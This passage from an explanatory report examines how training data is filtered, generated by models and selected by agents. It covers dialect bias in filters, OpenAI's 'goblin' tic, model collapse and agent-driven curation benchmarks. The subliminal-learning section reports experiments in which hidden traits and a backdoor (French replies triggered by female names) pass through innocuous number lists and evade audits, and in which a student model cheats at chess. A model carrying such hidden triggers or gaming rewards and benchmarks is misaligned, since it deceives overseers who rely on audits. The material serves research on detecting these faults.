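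They then ran 16 language, quality and toxicity filters on equal numbers of web texts in AAL and in White Mainstream English, the variety common on Wikipedia. Thirteen filters gave the mainstream texts higher average scores. These averages don't show how many texts each filter would remove, because that depends on the threshold. The mainstream texts were also about 50% longer, and length alone raised scores in the school newspaper study, so the comparison may overstate the effect of dialect.

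C4 exists both with and without the Shutterstock blocklist, so the list's actual removals can be calculated. The classifier labeled 447,032 documents as AAL in the version without the blocklist and 280,604 in the version with it. The blocklist removed 37% of these documents, compared with about 8% of all documents.

This finding is weaker than it sounds because the classifier often mislabelled other text as AAL. Three native speakers with training in linguistics read a sample of the texts. They found any feature of the dialect in only 23% of those to which the classifier had assigned at least a 90% probability of being AAL. Many of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names, and one was in Hawaiian Creole. About half of the texts in filtered C4 that looked like genuine AAL seemed unlikely to be by a native speaker, and some were companies' social media posts written to sound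 like one. The readers also found that the blocklist had removed many texts that stereotyped AAL speakers, as its users would want. Adding documents classified as AAL therefore does not necessarily make a corpus more representative of AAL speakers.

### Who gets mentioned

Stranisci and Hardmeier counted the people named in web samples from August 2024, matched the names to Wikidata entries that give gender and birthplace, and ran seven filters on the samples. The Shutterstock list removed 4.2% of the sentences that mentioned Western women and 2.3% of those that mentioned Western men. The toxicity classifiers removed less than 1% for every group. Part of the gap between Western women and men comes from the list working as intended, since the most common occupation among the removed Western women was pornographic actor.

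The quality classifiers had a much larger effect, in the opposite direction. The one trained on OpenWebText removed 44.6% of the mentions of Western men and 33.1% of the mentions of Western women. It removed 45% of all sentences but kept 69.3% of those that other filters had flagged as harmful, so abusive text made up a larger share of the corpus after quality filtering than before.

The latest audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, June 2026), tested four pretraining filters and three guardrails, which are models that screen what users type and what a finished system answers. One of the filters, the Shutterstock list, flagged 76.8% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. The other three filters showed no such increase, although Stranisci and colleagues blame all four in their conclusion.

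The researchers calculated these percentages only on the 72,659 sentences that at least one filter had flagged, so they show which filter flagged a sentence, not the chance that a filter removes a sentence about a transgender person. Suppose the filters together flag 100 of 10,000 sentences about one group and 1,000 of 10,000 about another. The list could account for 77 of the 100 and 485 of the 1,000, and it would still remove far fewer sentences about the first group.

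People rarely read what filters flag, but in the same study two linguistics students read 500 sentences and answered whether they would remove each one, what harm could come from keeping it and what harm could come from removing it. They would have kept 88.5% of the flagged text. For example, Dolma's toxicity classifier had flagged a sentence about scraping a wart to examine it, and one reader objected that people with warts would lose health information. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so 88.5% is not an estimate for flagged text in general, but it does show that a reader can easily find good text among what these filters reject.

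### The case for filtering

Unfiltered web text makes poor training data, and filtering often gives good results. DataComp tested many filters, and its best baseline on image-classification and similar tests included the CLIP filter. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) describes a method that removes toxicity from text while trying to keep its meaning. Models trained on the cleaned corpus were much less toxic but wrote slightly worse.

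It is less clear whether developers should remove all the abuse they can. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) tested models trained on C4 mixed with varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. Models trained on more 4chan text were more toxic at first. But after researchers steered the models away from toxic output, those trained on more 4chan text were less toxic, up to a limit. This is probably because a model has to recognise abuse before anyone can train it to avoid it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) accepts this but argues that filtering can still matter for especially harmful material.

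Some developers have stopped using quality classifiers. RefinedWeb, the 2023 web corpus behind the Falcon models, relied on fixed rules, a list of banned websites and unusually strict removal of duplicates, partly to avoid the biases of a trained filter. *Data Caricatures* found that AAL makes up 0.12% of RefinedWeb's documents, compared with about 0.08% of C4's, but the two corpora differ in too many ways to attribute this to the missing classifier. Fixed rules also favor some topics over others. In the *AboutMe* test, the rules that RefinedWeb borrowed from Google DeepMind's Gopher model removed 47% of pages on fashion and 19% of pages on law.

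Filtering image-text data by quality scores may not help at all. *FineVision* (2025), which presents an open dataset for training models on pictures and text, used a model to grade the examples on four scales and found that filtering by these grades was not effective.

### What reaches the finished model

All six audits measure what goes into a corpus. The largest gap in the evidence is that none of them compared models trained on filtered and unfiltered text to see what difference the missing material would have made.

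Finished models treat dialects differently. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) reviews an experiment in which native speakers judged answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to prompts in several varieties of English. They found the answers to minority dialects more stereotyping and condescending. Filters may have contributed, but the scarcity of such text on the web, the other sources that developers chose and the later stages of training may have too. Deas and colleagues found that most of the 16 filters scored transcripts of real AAL conversation higher than tweets or song lyrics. Such transcripts are rare online, so a developer who wants natural AAL would probably gain more from new sources than from a less strict filter.

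The evidence is better for image-text models. *FineVision* cites a 2024 study in which keeping only pairs with English text raised scores on Western-centred benchmarks but made the model worse at understanding other cultures and at serving poorer groups. A developer who checked only those benchmarks would have missed these losses.

### Checks that would catch the losses

The easiest check is to have a person approve the reference texts before anyone trains the classifier, since this decision affects the score of every page. The approver needs a list of the sources, each source's share and a description of the bad examples. It also helps to keep a small test set of writing the team knows is good, such as school newspapers from poor and rural areas or transcripts of dialect speech, and to compare how much of each group passes the filter. A blocklist is short enough to read in full, and a reader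 would have questioned "married to" at once.

The second check is to read a sample of rejects from each group. Of the 220,000 pages that the imaginary filter rejects, 51,000 (23%) are good. A reviewer who draws 200 rejects at random will find about 46 good pages and may conclude that the threshold is slightly too strict. If she draws 100 from each group, she will find about 16 good pages among the mainstream rejects and about 70 among the Scots ones. Reading only the examples near the cut-off, as the Dutch evaluators did, reveals a threshold that is a little too high but can miss good pages in a dialect that scores far below it. Samples of rejects also make it possible to estimate recall.

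Sorting the rejected pages into groups is the hard part, because the available software makes the kind of mistakes that the AAL speakers found. Grouping pages by website, topic or country is often safer for a first look, as the imaginary team did when it noticed that a whole forum was missing.

People who speak the language should then judge the texts, because an outsider may mistake a song lyric for everyday speech or a marketing slogan for authentic use of the language. Deas and colleagues paid three readers $22.50 an hour for about 1,100 judgements in total, which any serious developer could afford. The readers mostly agreed on whether a text contained AAL and whether a native speaker had written it. They agreed very little on whether a text was suitable for a language model to produce or whether it reinforced a stereotype.

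Adding more readers would not necessarily settle such questions. In the 2026 audit, the two students marked 41 sentences for removal because they treated sex workers as commodities, and marked 22 similar sentences for keeping because removing them would make sex workers invisible. Speakers can tell a developer what a text is and what would be lost by removing it, but whoever is responsible for the data recipe still has to choose between the two harms and record the reason.

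## When models write the data that trains the next model

Filtering can only select from text that already exists. When a developer needs something the web has little of, such as worked solutions to one kind of maths problem, the quickest way to get it is to have a model write it. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes the practice as an answer to growing demand for training data. Developers also use model-written data to copy abilities from one model to another. In *distillation*, a *teacher* model answers many prompts and a *student* model trains on the answers.

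A recurring flaw in a teacher model appears in some share of everything the model writes, whereas a person's mistake on a website usually affects one page among billions. A student model that learns the flaw may later become a teacher and pass it on.

### How a habit grows

Suppose the imaginary team now builds a chatbot and releases a new version every few months. Each version trains on a mixture of human-written answers and answers from the previous version that an LLM judge has accepted. The judge accepts answers with a certain figure of speech $a$ times as often as other answers. Let $s$ be the model-written share of the mixture, $p_0$ the share of human-written answers that contain the figure of speech, and $p_n$ the share of version $n$'s answers that do. If each version simply reproduces the frequencies in its training data, then while the habit is rare

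$$p_{n+1} \approx s\,a\,p_n + (1-s)\,p_0.$$

If half the training data is model-written and the judge accepts examples with the habit 1.5 times as often as examples without it, the habit levels off at twice the rate in human writing. If 80% of the data is model-written, the same preference makes the habit grow by more than a fifth with each model version until it is no longer rare. In either case, a person who read some of the judge's decisions would probably not notice such a mild preference.

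Reinforcement learning can have the same effect within a single model version. The model writes several answers to a prompt, each answer receives a *reward* (often a score from another model), and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. If the reward slightly favors one kind of answer, the model can come to produce that kind much more often after many rounds.

### OpenAI's goblins

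OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a real habit of this kind. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model had become oddly overfamiliar. Staff looked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked them to check those words too. They found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. No test score had dropped and no training metric had spiked. Even after seeing these counts, staff did not find the increase especially alarming.

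The habit came back more strongly in GPT-5.4, and this time staff looked at where it occurred. One of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose, "Nerdy", came with an instruction to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so the word appeared about 78 times as often in Nerdy responses as in other responses.

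OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the creature outputs higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets, though this figure does not measure how large the advantage was. Nobody had decided to reward goblins, and a person who reviewed the Nerdy instruction would have found a request for playfulness and probably approved it.

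OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instruction was present, but mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same relative proportion without the instruction as with it. The company also describes a feedback loop in which some rewarded answers contain the tic, the model produces it more often, staff use some of the model's outputs as fine-tuning examples, and the model trained on those examples produces the tic even more readily. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tic words, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

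The comparison of outputs shows directly that the reward favoured the words, but the evidence for the loop is weaker. OpenAI found the words in the data but published no experiment in which it trained a model without those examples. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality and still mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, which is what a loop would produce. However, its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause, so the faulty reward may also have contributed. Researchers outside the company have started to study this kind of spread on a small scale. For *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a small model answered 10,000 ordinary prompts under a nerdy instruction to include a goblin every time, and only answers that included one went into the dataset.

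OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, and employees who tested it in Codex immediately noticed its references to goblins. Users noticed too, and one wrote on X that the model could not stop calling software bugs "gremlins" and "goblins", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s ‘goblin’ problem*. As a stopgap, OpenAI instructed Codex to avoid mentioning goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they were clearly relevant to the user's query, an instruction quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

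Reading answers one at a time is a poor way to find such a habit, because a single goblin is harmless. Suppose the word "goblin" appears in one answer in 2,000, and the next version of the model uses it 175% more often, in about one answer in 730. Someone who reads 200 of the new answers will see no goblin about three times in four. A program that searches a million answers from each version will find about 500 in the old set and 1,375 in the new one. The program can also find the word without being told what to look for, by comparing the frequency of every word in the two sets and listing the largest rises. A person can read the top of that list in an hour.

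A total is not enough, though. OpenAI's first goblin count showed a 175% rise, but the company found the cause only months later, when it split the count by personality. An auditor likewise has to split a filter's pass rates by dialect.

### Model collapse

Goblins became too common, but model-written data can also make things disappear. This is harder to notice because no item in the data shows what is missing. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported that models degrade when they are repeatedly trained on the output of earlier models, an effect known as *model collapse*.

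Rare material tends to disappear first. Suppose one page in a thousand is about beekeeping, and a model that has learned this proportion exactly writes 1,000 new pages. There is a 37% chance that none of them is about beekeeping. If that happens and the next model trains only on these pages, it cannot learn about beekeeping, and neither can any later model trained only on the previous model's pages.

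This example assumes that the developer discards the old data each time. The main reply to the collapse results, made by Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues in 2024 and by others since, was that developers can keep the old data and add the new. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) reviews this work and notes that replacing data and accumulating it can have very different effects.

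A simple case shows why. Suppose the team wants to estimate one number, such as the average length of a news article. It starts with a batch of human-written articles, whose average is off by some random error with variance $\sigma^2$. A model then writes a second batch of the same size around that estimate, which adds a new random error of the same variance, and so on. If the team uses only the latest batch, the errors add up, and after $n$ batches the variance is $n\sigma^2$. If it averages all the batches so far, the error in batch $i$ moves the estimate by only $1/i$ of its size, and the variance is

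$$\sigma^2\left(1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\dots+\frac{1}{n^2}\right) < 1.65\,\sigma^2.$$

After ten batches, the variance is ten times the original if the team replaces its data and about 1.55 times if it accumulates data. By then, only a tenth of the accumulated data is human-written.

Keeping old data is a weaker defence against a habit like the goblins, because a habit pushes every batch in the same direction. If each model-written batch is also too high by a fixed amount $b$, then after ten batches the estimate is too high by $9b$ if each new batch replaces the old data, and by about $1.9b$ if the old data is kept. Even when the old data is kept, the error continues to grow without limit, though ever more slowly. To limit it, the team has to keep the human-written share constant as the dataset grows, which requires knowing which items people wrote.

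Later work has also qualified the reply. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* cites a 2025 result by Barzilai and Shamir that accumulation avoids collapse only under certain mathematical conditions. It also cites studies in which the outcome depends on how good the first model was and how much real data remains. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* holds that even a small proportion of synthetic data can induce collapse. Part of this disagreement is probably about what "collapse" means. Some researchers use the word for a loss of variety, some for a rise in error, and some for a failure to improve with more data as fast as a model should. A small synthetic share could plausibly cause the last of these without doing visible damage. These findings don't mean that developers should avoid synthetic data, because adding synthetic text in a later stage of training, as the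 Allen Institute did for Olmo 3, is very different from training a model on its own output ten times over.

Recent work emphasizes verification more, with a program or a person checking each model-written item and discarding the failures. A program can run code to see whether it works, or compare the solution to a maths problem with the known answer. These checks add information that the model did not supply. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which a verified subset of synthetic data did substantially better than unverified data, and in some settings better than the full human-written dataset.

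Verification protects only the property it checks. A correct solution can still contain an irrelevant mention of goblins, and a checker that accepts only the most common method reduces variety. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* cites work from 2026 in which biased selection sped up collapse. If the verifier is a language model, it may also make the same errors as the model that wrote the data.

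### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Both kinds of fault discussed so far leave countable traces. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described *subliminal learning*, in which data passes on a trait that it seems unrelated to.

In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) describe and repeat the subliminal learning experiment. They give a teacher model a standing instruction such as "You love owls" and ask it to continue short lists of numbers. They discard every completion that contains anything except numbers in the requested format. They then train a student, which starts as the same model without the instruction, on the remaining lists and ask it to name its favourite animal. In one run, with 25,800 lists from a teacher instructed to love cats, the student answered "cat" 87% of the time.

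The student and teacher usually need to start from the same model. Cloud and colleagues found that a preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) confirmed this in *Beyond Owls* with a different trait, skill at counting letters. They trained a Qwen model to count letters well, had it answer unrelated questions, and used the answers to train an NVIDIA Nemotron model. The Nemotron model counted correctly 9.8% of the time before this training and 9.5% after. Direct practice raised its score to 80.9%, so it was able to learn the skill.

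Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation of how numbers can carry a love of owls. While a model processes text, its internal state is a long list of numbers, $h$. The researchers measured how far the instruction shifts this state on average,

$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}\left[h(\text{owl instruction}) - h(\text{neutral instruction})\right],$$

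where the average runs over many number prompts. The shift makes the model more likely to mention owls, and it also slightly changes which numbers the model writes. A student built in the same way can fit those numbers by learning a similar shift, and the preference for owls comes with it. A different model represents owls differently, so the same numbers do not push it towards them.

Blank and colleagues tested the explanation in two ways. When they removed the shift from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, nearly all of the effect disappeared. They also added the student's learned shift to an untrained model, which then showed the preference.

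### How far to trust the effect

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argued that the effect is a product of LoRA, a training method that leaves a model's weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, whose size is called its *rank*. They found the effect strongest at intermediate ranks, weak at very low and very high ones, and absent when they trained all the weights. They also found that it depended on the system prompt. In one setting, a Qwen student named "wolf" 50.4% of the time with the system prompt used in its training and 12.9% with a blank one, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model. They did not find the effect in Llama 3.1.

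Feng and colleagues showed that the claim about LoRA was wrong. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate (the size of each training step) for every rank. When each rank had its best learning rate, the smallest add-ons carried the trait most strongly. Training all the weights on the 25,800 lists gave 3%, but training them on 500,000 different lists also carried the trait strongly. A developer would not expect this, because larger datasets usually make training safer and more predictable. The correction does not affect the finding about instructions, because Feng and colleagues also tested their students under the instruction used in training.

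The traits in these experiments are mostly trivial. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found that the original method worked meaningfully in only one of four models, and failed for a more complicated message such as "AI is superior to humans". Dubiński and colleagues got further with modified methods. A student trained on ordinary answers from the letter-counting teacher improved from 27.3% to 59.8%. Another student picked up a backdoor from number lists alone, replying in French to 23.5% of prompts that contained a female name and to no other prompts. A third tried to cheat in 58.3% of chess games that could be won only by cheating, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model.

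The French and chess students trained on the teacher's probabilities for each possible next word, which contain much more information than the text it wrote. When the researchers trained students only on the written numbers, the backdoor needed 4.5 million lists instead of 90,000, and the student replied in French to at most 17% of the female-name prompts. Dubiński and colleagues call their results an existence proof and do not claim that this happens in commercial training. That reading seems right, because several groups have reproduced the effect but nobody has shown how often it matters in a large and varied dataset.

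### Why neither a reader nor a filter finds it

An unbiased model could have written any one of the number lists, so a reviewer cannot detect the trait by studying a single list. The trait slightly changes how often certain numbers appear across thousands of lists. Someone with a second set of lists, written by the same model without the instruction, could find those changes by counting. But the counts would not show that the changes are linked to owls, because that link depends on the model's parameters.

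Removing suspicious words does not help much either. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, hid a company's name from a student model's training signal. The student's probability of producing the name still rose to 0.40 on average, about 2,500 times its starting value, because related words carried the preference. In other tests, a tendency to agree with users' false statements passed to the student, and none of the four audits Madl tried detected it. In a small artificial network, he found a test that predicted transfer before training, but he could not validate one for any trait that language models pass on naturally. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, see some promise in examining how data would change a model's weights. In their experiments, those changes lined up with the teacher's hidden trait.

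Readers can sometimes detect a hidden preference in ordinary prose. In *phantom transfer*, another 2026 experiment that Feng and colleagues review, a teacher model with a hidden fondness for something, such as the United Kingdom, answers everyday questions. A filter and an LLM judge remove every answer that seems to refer to it. Student models still pick up the fondness, even when they are built from other models. But later work found that subtle traces remained in the text, and that people and LLM judges could often identify them by reading. A reader who knows what to look for may therefore catch them, though the judge in the experiment also knew and still let through enough to pass on the fondness.

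A model can shape training data without writing any of it. Feng and colleagues also studied a method that takes an existing set of paired answers, one preferred and one rejected, and keeps the pairs that a model instructed to love owls would be especially likely to rank the same way. A student trained on the selected pairs can acquire the preference for owls, even though the text of the pairs is unchanged. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) reports that a biased LLM judge can shift a student just by choosing which of two answers is better. A dataset's history should therefore include any filter or judge used on it, as well as the model that wrote it.

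### Reading, counting and knowing the source

Suppose the imaginary team has 50,000 model-written answers for its chatbot. A person who reads a random sample of 100 can find fairly common faults that are visible in a single answer, such as invented quotations, wrong dates, condescension or replies to a question nobody asked.

A reviewer needs a program to find faults in the proportions of the data, such as too many mentions of goblins or too few of beekeeping. The program can count words, topics, answer lengths and dialects, and compare the counts with those for the previous version and for human-written answers. The reviewer chooses the comparison and decides which differences matter. She would miss a gap if the comparison set had already lost the same material, so at least one set should come from people.

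For subliminal traits, which neither method detects, the useful check is provenance. For each batch of answers, the record should name the exact model that wrote them, the model it was developed from, the standing instructions and prompts, and every filter or judge that helped select them. The reviewer first checks whether the writer and the model to be trained share an origin, which is most likely when a developer trains on its own models' output. If they do, she can ask for answers from a model in another family. This lowers the risk but doesn't remove it, since Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between different models. She also needs to know the planned training method, because the same data passed on a trait strongly under some settings and hardly at all under others.

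If the team keeps the original teacher model, the reviewer can use the record to find which model to test. Asking one teacher a few thousand questions is far easier than searching millions of its answers for something invisible. Such tests can miss a behaviour with a trigger, as questions without female names would have missed the French replies, so she also has to check what the teacher was trained on. Web text often has no such record, because few pages are labelled to show whether a model wrote them, or which one. Admitting only pages from before a certain date is a crude substitute, but it can at least keep a reserve of human writing.

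Provenance records also help after someone finds a fault. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's data for creature words, it kept finding more kinds of creature. A team that has recorded which model wrote each answer can remove all of the affected model's answers at once, including those with tics nobody has thought to look for.

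## Agents that choose training data by trial and error

A developer who uses filters, teacher models and judges has many settings to choose, such as each threshold, the share of data from each source and the order of the steps. No choice is best for every model, so people usually choose by trial and error. A curation agent can take over this work.

### The loop

Designs differ in detail, but the agent usually repeats these steps:

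1. Inspect the candidate pool and the results of earlier rounds.
2. Write a data recipe, or change an existing one.
3. Run the recipe to build a training set.
4. Train a model on that set, always from the same starting point and with the same settings.
5. Test the model and read its score.
6. Keep the recipe if it has the best score so far, and use what happened to plan the next round.

When the rounds run out, the result is the recipe with the best score. In symbols, let $D$ be the pool, $r(D)$ the training set that recipe $r$ builds from it, $B$ the largest number of items allowed and $M_0$ the starting model. If $T$ stands for training and $E$ for testing, the agent is looking for

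$$r^* = \arg\max_{r:\ |r(D)|\le B} S(r), \qquad S(r) = E\big(T(M_0,\, r(D))\big).$$

The budget $B$ forces the agent to choose among data, because otherwise it could often raise the score $S$ just by adding more. $S$ is a proxy, and the formula leaves out what the developer wants, such as a model that is useful to its customers and does not repeat their private details. The agent works only on $S$, so people have to make sure that a higher $S$ means a better model.

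### CURATION-BENCH

*Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, published in June 2026, introduced CURATION-BENCH, a test environment in which coding agents run this loop. In the main experiment, an agent had to choose 10,000 training examples to fine-tune LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. It chose from LLaVA-665K, a public collection of 665,298 examples, most of them pictures with questions and answers. The agent had ten rounds. After each, the system trained a fresh copy of the model and gave the agent the model's scores on eight public benchmarks, along with their average on a scale of roughly 0 to 100. The agent could write any selection program but could not change the training settings or the evaluation code.

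The researchers ran three sessions per agent and recorded the best score in each session.

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (the base model) | 28.8 |
| 10,000 random examples, mean of ten draws | 31.9 |
| 10,000 random examples, best of ten draws | 32.5 |
| 10,000 examples, best published selection method | 33.6 |
| 10,000 examples, best unguided agent, mean of three sessions | 33.7 |
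| 10,000 examples, best run that had to adapt published methods | 34.9 |
| 100,000 random examples | 33.7 |
| All 665,298 examples | 37.1 |

The best unguided agent was Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, running Opus 4.7. Although it wasn't built for choosing training data, it did as well with 10,000 examples as random choice did with 100,000. It also matched a published method that needs about ten times as much computing for selection as for the final training.

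The gap between 31.9 and 33.7 overstates the agent's skill, though, because the agent's figure is the best of ten attempts. The researchers also make the fair comparison, with the best of ten random draws, and the agent's lead there is 1.2 points. The other agents in the main comparison had smaller leads. OpenAI's Codex reached 33.3, and two agents built on open models reached 33.2 and 32.8. When the researchers changed the model or the pool, Claude Code beat random choice by only 0.4 points in each of three combinations. It did much better at filtering 8.77 million image-text pairs from DataComp for training a small CLIP model from scratch, scoring 0.166 on average over 38 tasks, compared with 0.147 for the best published filter and 0.134 for training on every pair.

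### What the agents tried

The unguided agents mostly adjusted how much data to take from each source. In the first round of one Claude Code session, the agent balanced the five sources that contain pictures and dropped a sixth that contains only text. It then tried, in order, 2,000 examples from each source, more everyday photographs, fewer everyday photographs, and more questions about text in pictures, and finished at 33.74. In a Codex session, the agent mainly tried different random seeds (the numbers that determine which items a random draw picks) in three of the ten rounds.

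A language model labeled every round. In the unguided Claude Code sessions, it classified 27% of rounds as moving to a new type of recipe, 57% as having an evidence-based justification, and 47% as shallow adjustments. Giving the agent a list of possible strategies or a library of research paper summaries produced more new types of recipe or better justifications, but neither raised the best score. The agent often named an ambitious method in its plan and then implemented a simple one.

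Two stricter protocols changed the agent's behavior. Under the self-research protocol, the agent had to record an observation, a hypothesis and an expected effect before each change, and cite evidence. The share of justified rounds rose to 91%, and the share of shallow rounds fell to 9%. But the mean score fell to 32.9, below the unguided agent's score and not far above that of the best random draw.

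The agent's notes suggest one reason. In one session it proposed moving 200 of the 10,000 examples from a set of questions about book covers to a set of everyday photographs. It cited a page of observations from earlier runs and predicted a gain of 0.1 to 0.3 points. The score rose by 0.2, and the agent kept the change. But earlier in the same session, the agent had repeated a recipe with a different random seed and the score had fallen by 0.8. A test this noisy can't detect a gain of 0.2, however detailed the agent's reasoning. The protocol also banned various simple moves, some of which may have been useful, and the experiment did not separate the effect of the bans from the effect of the noise.

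The other protocol required the agent to pick a published method in each round, explain why it applied, adapt it to the data and implement it. Every round now counted as justified, none as shallow, and 67% introduced a new type of recipe. In the most successful session, the first five rounds scored below the random baseline. In the sixth, the agent measured how badly the base model predicted each of 50,000 examples and selected the 10,000 it predicted worst, which raised the score to 33.7. In the ninth, it also removed examples whose answers were in the worst-predicted 5%, reasoning that these were probably garbled. That recipe scored 34.9, more than a published method did with 100,000 examples.

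Only one of the three sessions went this well. They ranged from 32.6 to 34.9 and averaged 34.0, just 0.3 above the unguided agent. The protocol clearly made the agent explore more, but three sessions are too few to show that it reliably produces better data. Newer models may also need less forcing to explore.

### AutoData and larger models

Training a large model in every round would cost far too much, so AutoData (Meng et al., September 2026) searched with a small one. Its agent chose 14.4 million documents from NVIDIA's ClimbMix corpus. To score a recipe, the system drew 880,000 of the chosen documents and trained a 125-million-parameter language model on them four times with different seeds, which took about ten minutes on four GPUs. Agents based on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote 1,200 recipes in all.

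Half the searches optimised bits per byte, which measures how well the model predicts unseen ClimbMix text. The other half optimised CORE, an average over 22 tests of reading, common sense and general knowledge. Meng and colleagues then trained larger models on the data selected by the best recipe from each kind of search, without further tuning. The table shows bits per byte, where lower is better.

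| Model size (parameters) | Random choice | Recipe found with bits per byte | Recipe found with CORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.9484 | 0.9475 | 0.9529 |
| 286 million | 0.8477 | 0.8473 | 0.8474 |
| 537 million | 0.7806 | 0.7802 | 0.7791 |
| 897 million | 0.7346 | 0.7349 | 0.7334 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.7055 | 0.7065 | 0.7064 |

At sizes up to 897 million parameters, at least one of the two recipes beat random choice, but by no more than 0.2%. At 1.3 billion parameters, random choice did slightly better than both. Meng and colleagues report that the gains at the four smaller sizes are statistically significant. This is plausible because repeated runs differed very little, but gains this small have little practical value. On CORE, the better recipe beat random choice at every size except 537 million parameters, scoring 0.273 against 0.261 at the largest size, but none of these gains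 was statistically significant.

The paper correctly claims to outperform human-designed pipelines, but those pipelines were weak baselines. A quality classifier, a predictability filter and a method for optimising the mix of topics all did worse on bits per byte than random selection at every size. NVIDIA had already filtered ClimbMix heavily, so little obvious junk remained. The test text also came from ClimbMix, so the score favours training sets that resemble ClimbMix, as a random sample of it does.

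### How repeated selection inflates a score

Suppose an agent tries $n$ equally good recipes, and luck in the choice of items and in training shifts each score by a random amount with standard deviation $\sigma$. If these shifts follow a normal distribution, the highest score will on average exceed the true score by $1.54\sigma$ for 10 recipes, $2.25\sigma$ for 50 and $2.75\sigma$ for 200. In CURATION-BENCH, random draws of 10,000 examples had a standard deviation of about 0.3 points, so the best of ten should exceed the mean by about half a point, and the observed difference was 0.6 points.

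The best score therefore rises with the number of rounds even if the agent learns nothing. When the researchers extended sessions from 10 to 50 rounds, average results kept improving, and they suggest that search is a good use of computing power when new data is scarce. They may be right, but luck alone would account for about 0.2 points of any gain between 10 and 50 rounds. A fresh test of the winning recipes would show how much of the improvement was real.

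In AutoData, the recipe found with CORE scored 7.3 standard deviations above the comparison level during the search. When Meng and colleagues trained models of the same size three more times, the recipe scored 0.114 against 0.104 for random choice, a gap smaller than the standard deviation of the random runs. The search and the retest may measure spread differently, so the two results may not be exactly comparable, but a winner picked from 200 candidates will usually do worse the second time. Training four models per recipe reduced the effect of luck in training, but not of luck in the sample of documents or the choice of tests.

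*DataChef* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to write data recipes. Training a model for every recipe would have been too slow, so an LLM judge graded a sample of the data that each recipe produced, and the grade served as the reward. Across six tasks, the judge's grades had an average correlation of 0.59 with the real test results, so they accounted for roughly a third of the variation.

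The paper's abstract reports that a DataChef recipe raised a small model's score to 66.7 on AIME'25, a set of competition maths problems, compared with 33.3 for the manufacturer's own finished version. That recipe was the most promising of 32. A recipe chosen at random from those that ran successfully scored 30.0. Chen and colleagues fairly label the 66.7 an approximate upper bound in their results, but a developer who runs the system once should expect a score closer to 30.

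An agent that sees the same eight benchmarks in every round can also overfit without any luck, by learning what raises scores on them. In the self-research session, the score on MMMU, a test of academic subjects with many multiple-choice questions, fell from 34.7 to 26.0 when the agent favoured long conversations over short ones. The agent concluded that it had removed the short multiple-choice examples that taught the model the format. If so, keeping these examples raises the score mainly by teaching the model the test format, which may be of little use to someone asking about a photograph.

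The usual remedy is a final test that plays no part in the search. Neither CURATION-BENCH nor AutoData describes one. CURATION-BENCH reports results on the same eight benchmarks that guided the agent. AutoData keeps one part of ClimbMix out of the training pool, but uses it both to guide the search and to report results. It also tests each recipe on larger models and on the measure that its search did not optimise, which partly substitutes for a final test. The framework of Ding and colleagues, which hides some test results from the agents, comes closer to what a developer needs.

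### Test answers in the training data

*Benchmark contamination* happens when the training set contains the questions or answers of a test, so the model can score well by remembering them. Selecting data by trial and error makes this problem worse. Suppose 200 of the 665,298 examples copy test questions, and all 200 come from one small source. A random choice of 10,000 examples would include about three of them, but an agent that found that this source always raised the score could include all 200 without knowing why.

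CURATION-BENCH audits the agent's selection for overlap with the eight benchmarks. A program converts each question and answer to plain lower-case text, then looks for exact matches and for passages that share most of their eight-word phrases. If the exact-match rate for a benchmark reaches 10%, or the near-match rate 20%, the agent has to revise its selection. At half those rates, it gets a warning but may continue. A set with a 9% exact-match rate could therefore go into training, which seems far too lenient when the same benchmarks measure the agent's success. The main text describes the audit as compulsory, but an appendix says that an agent "may" run it.

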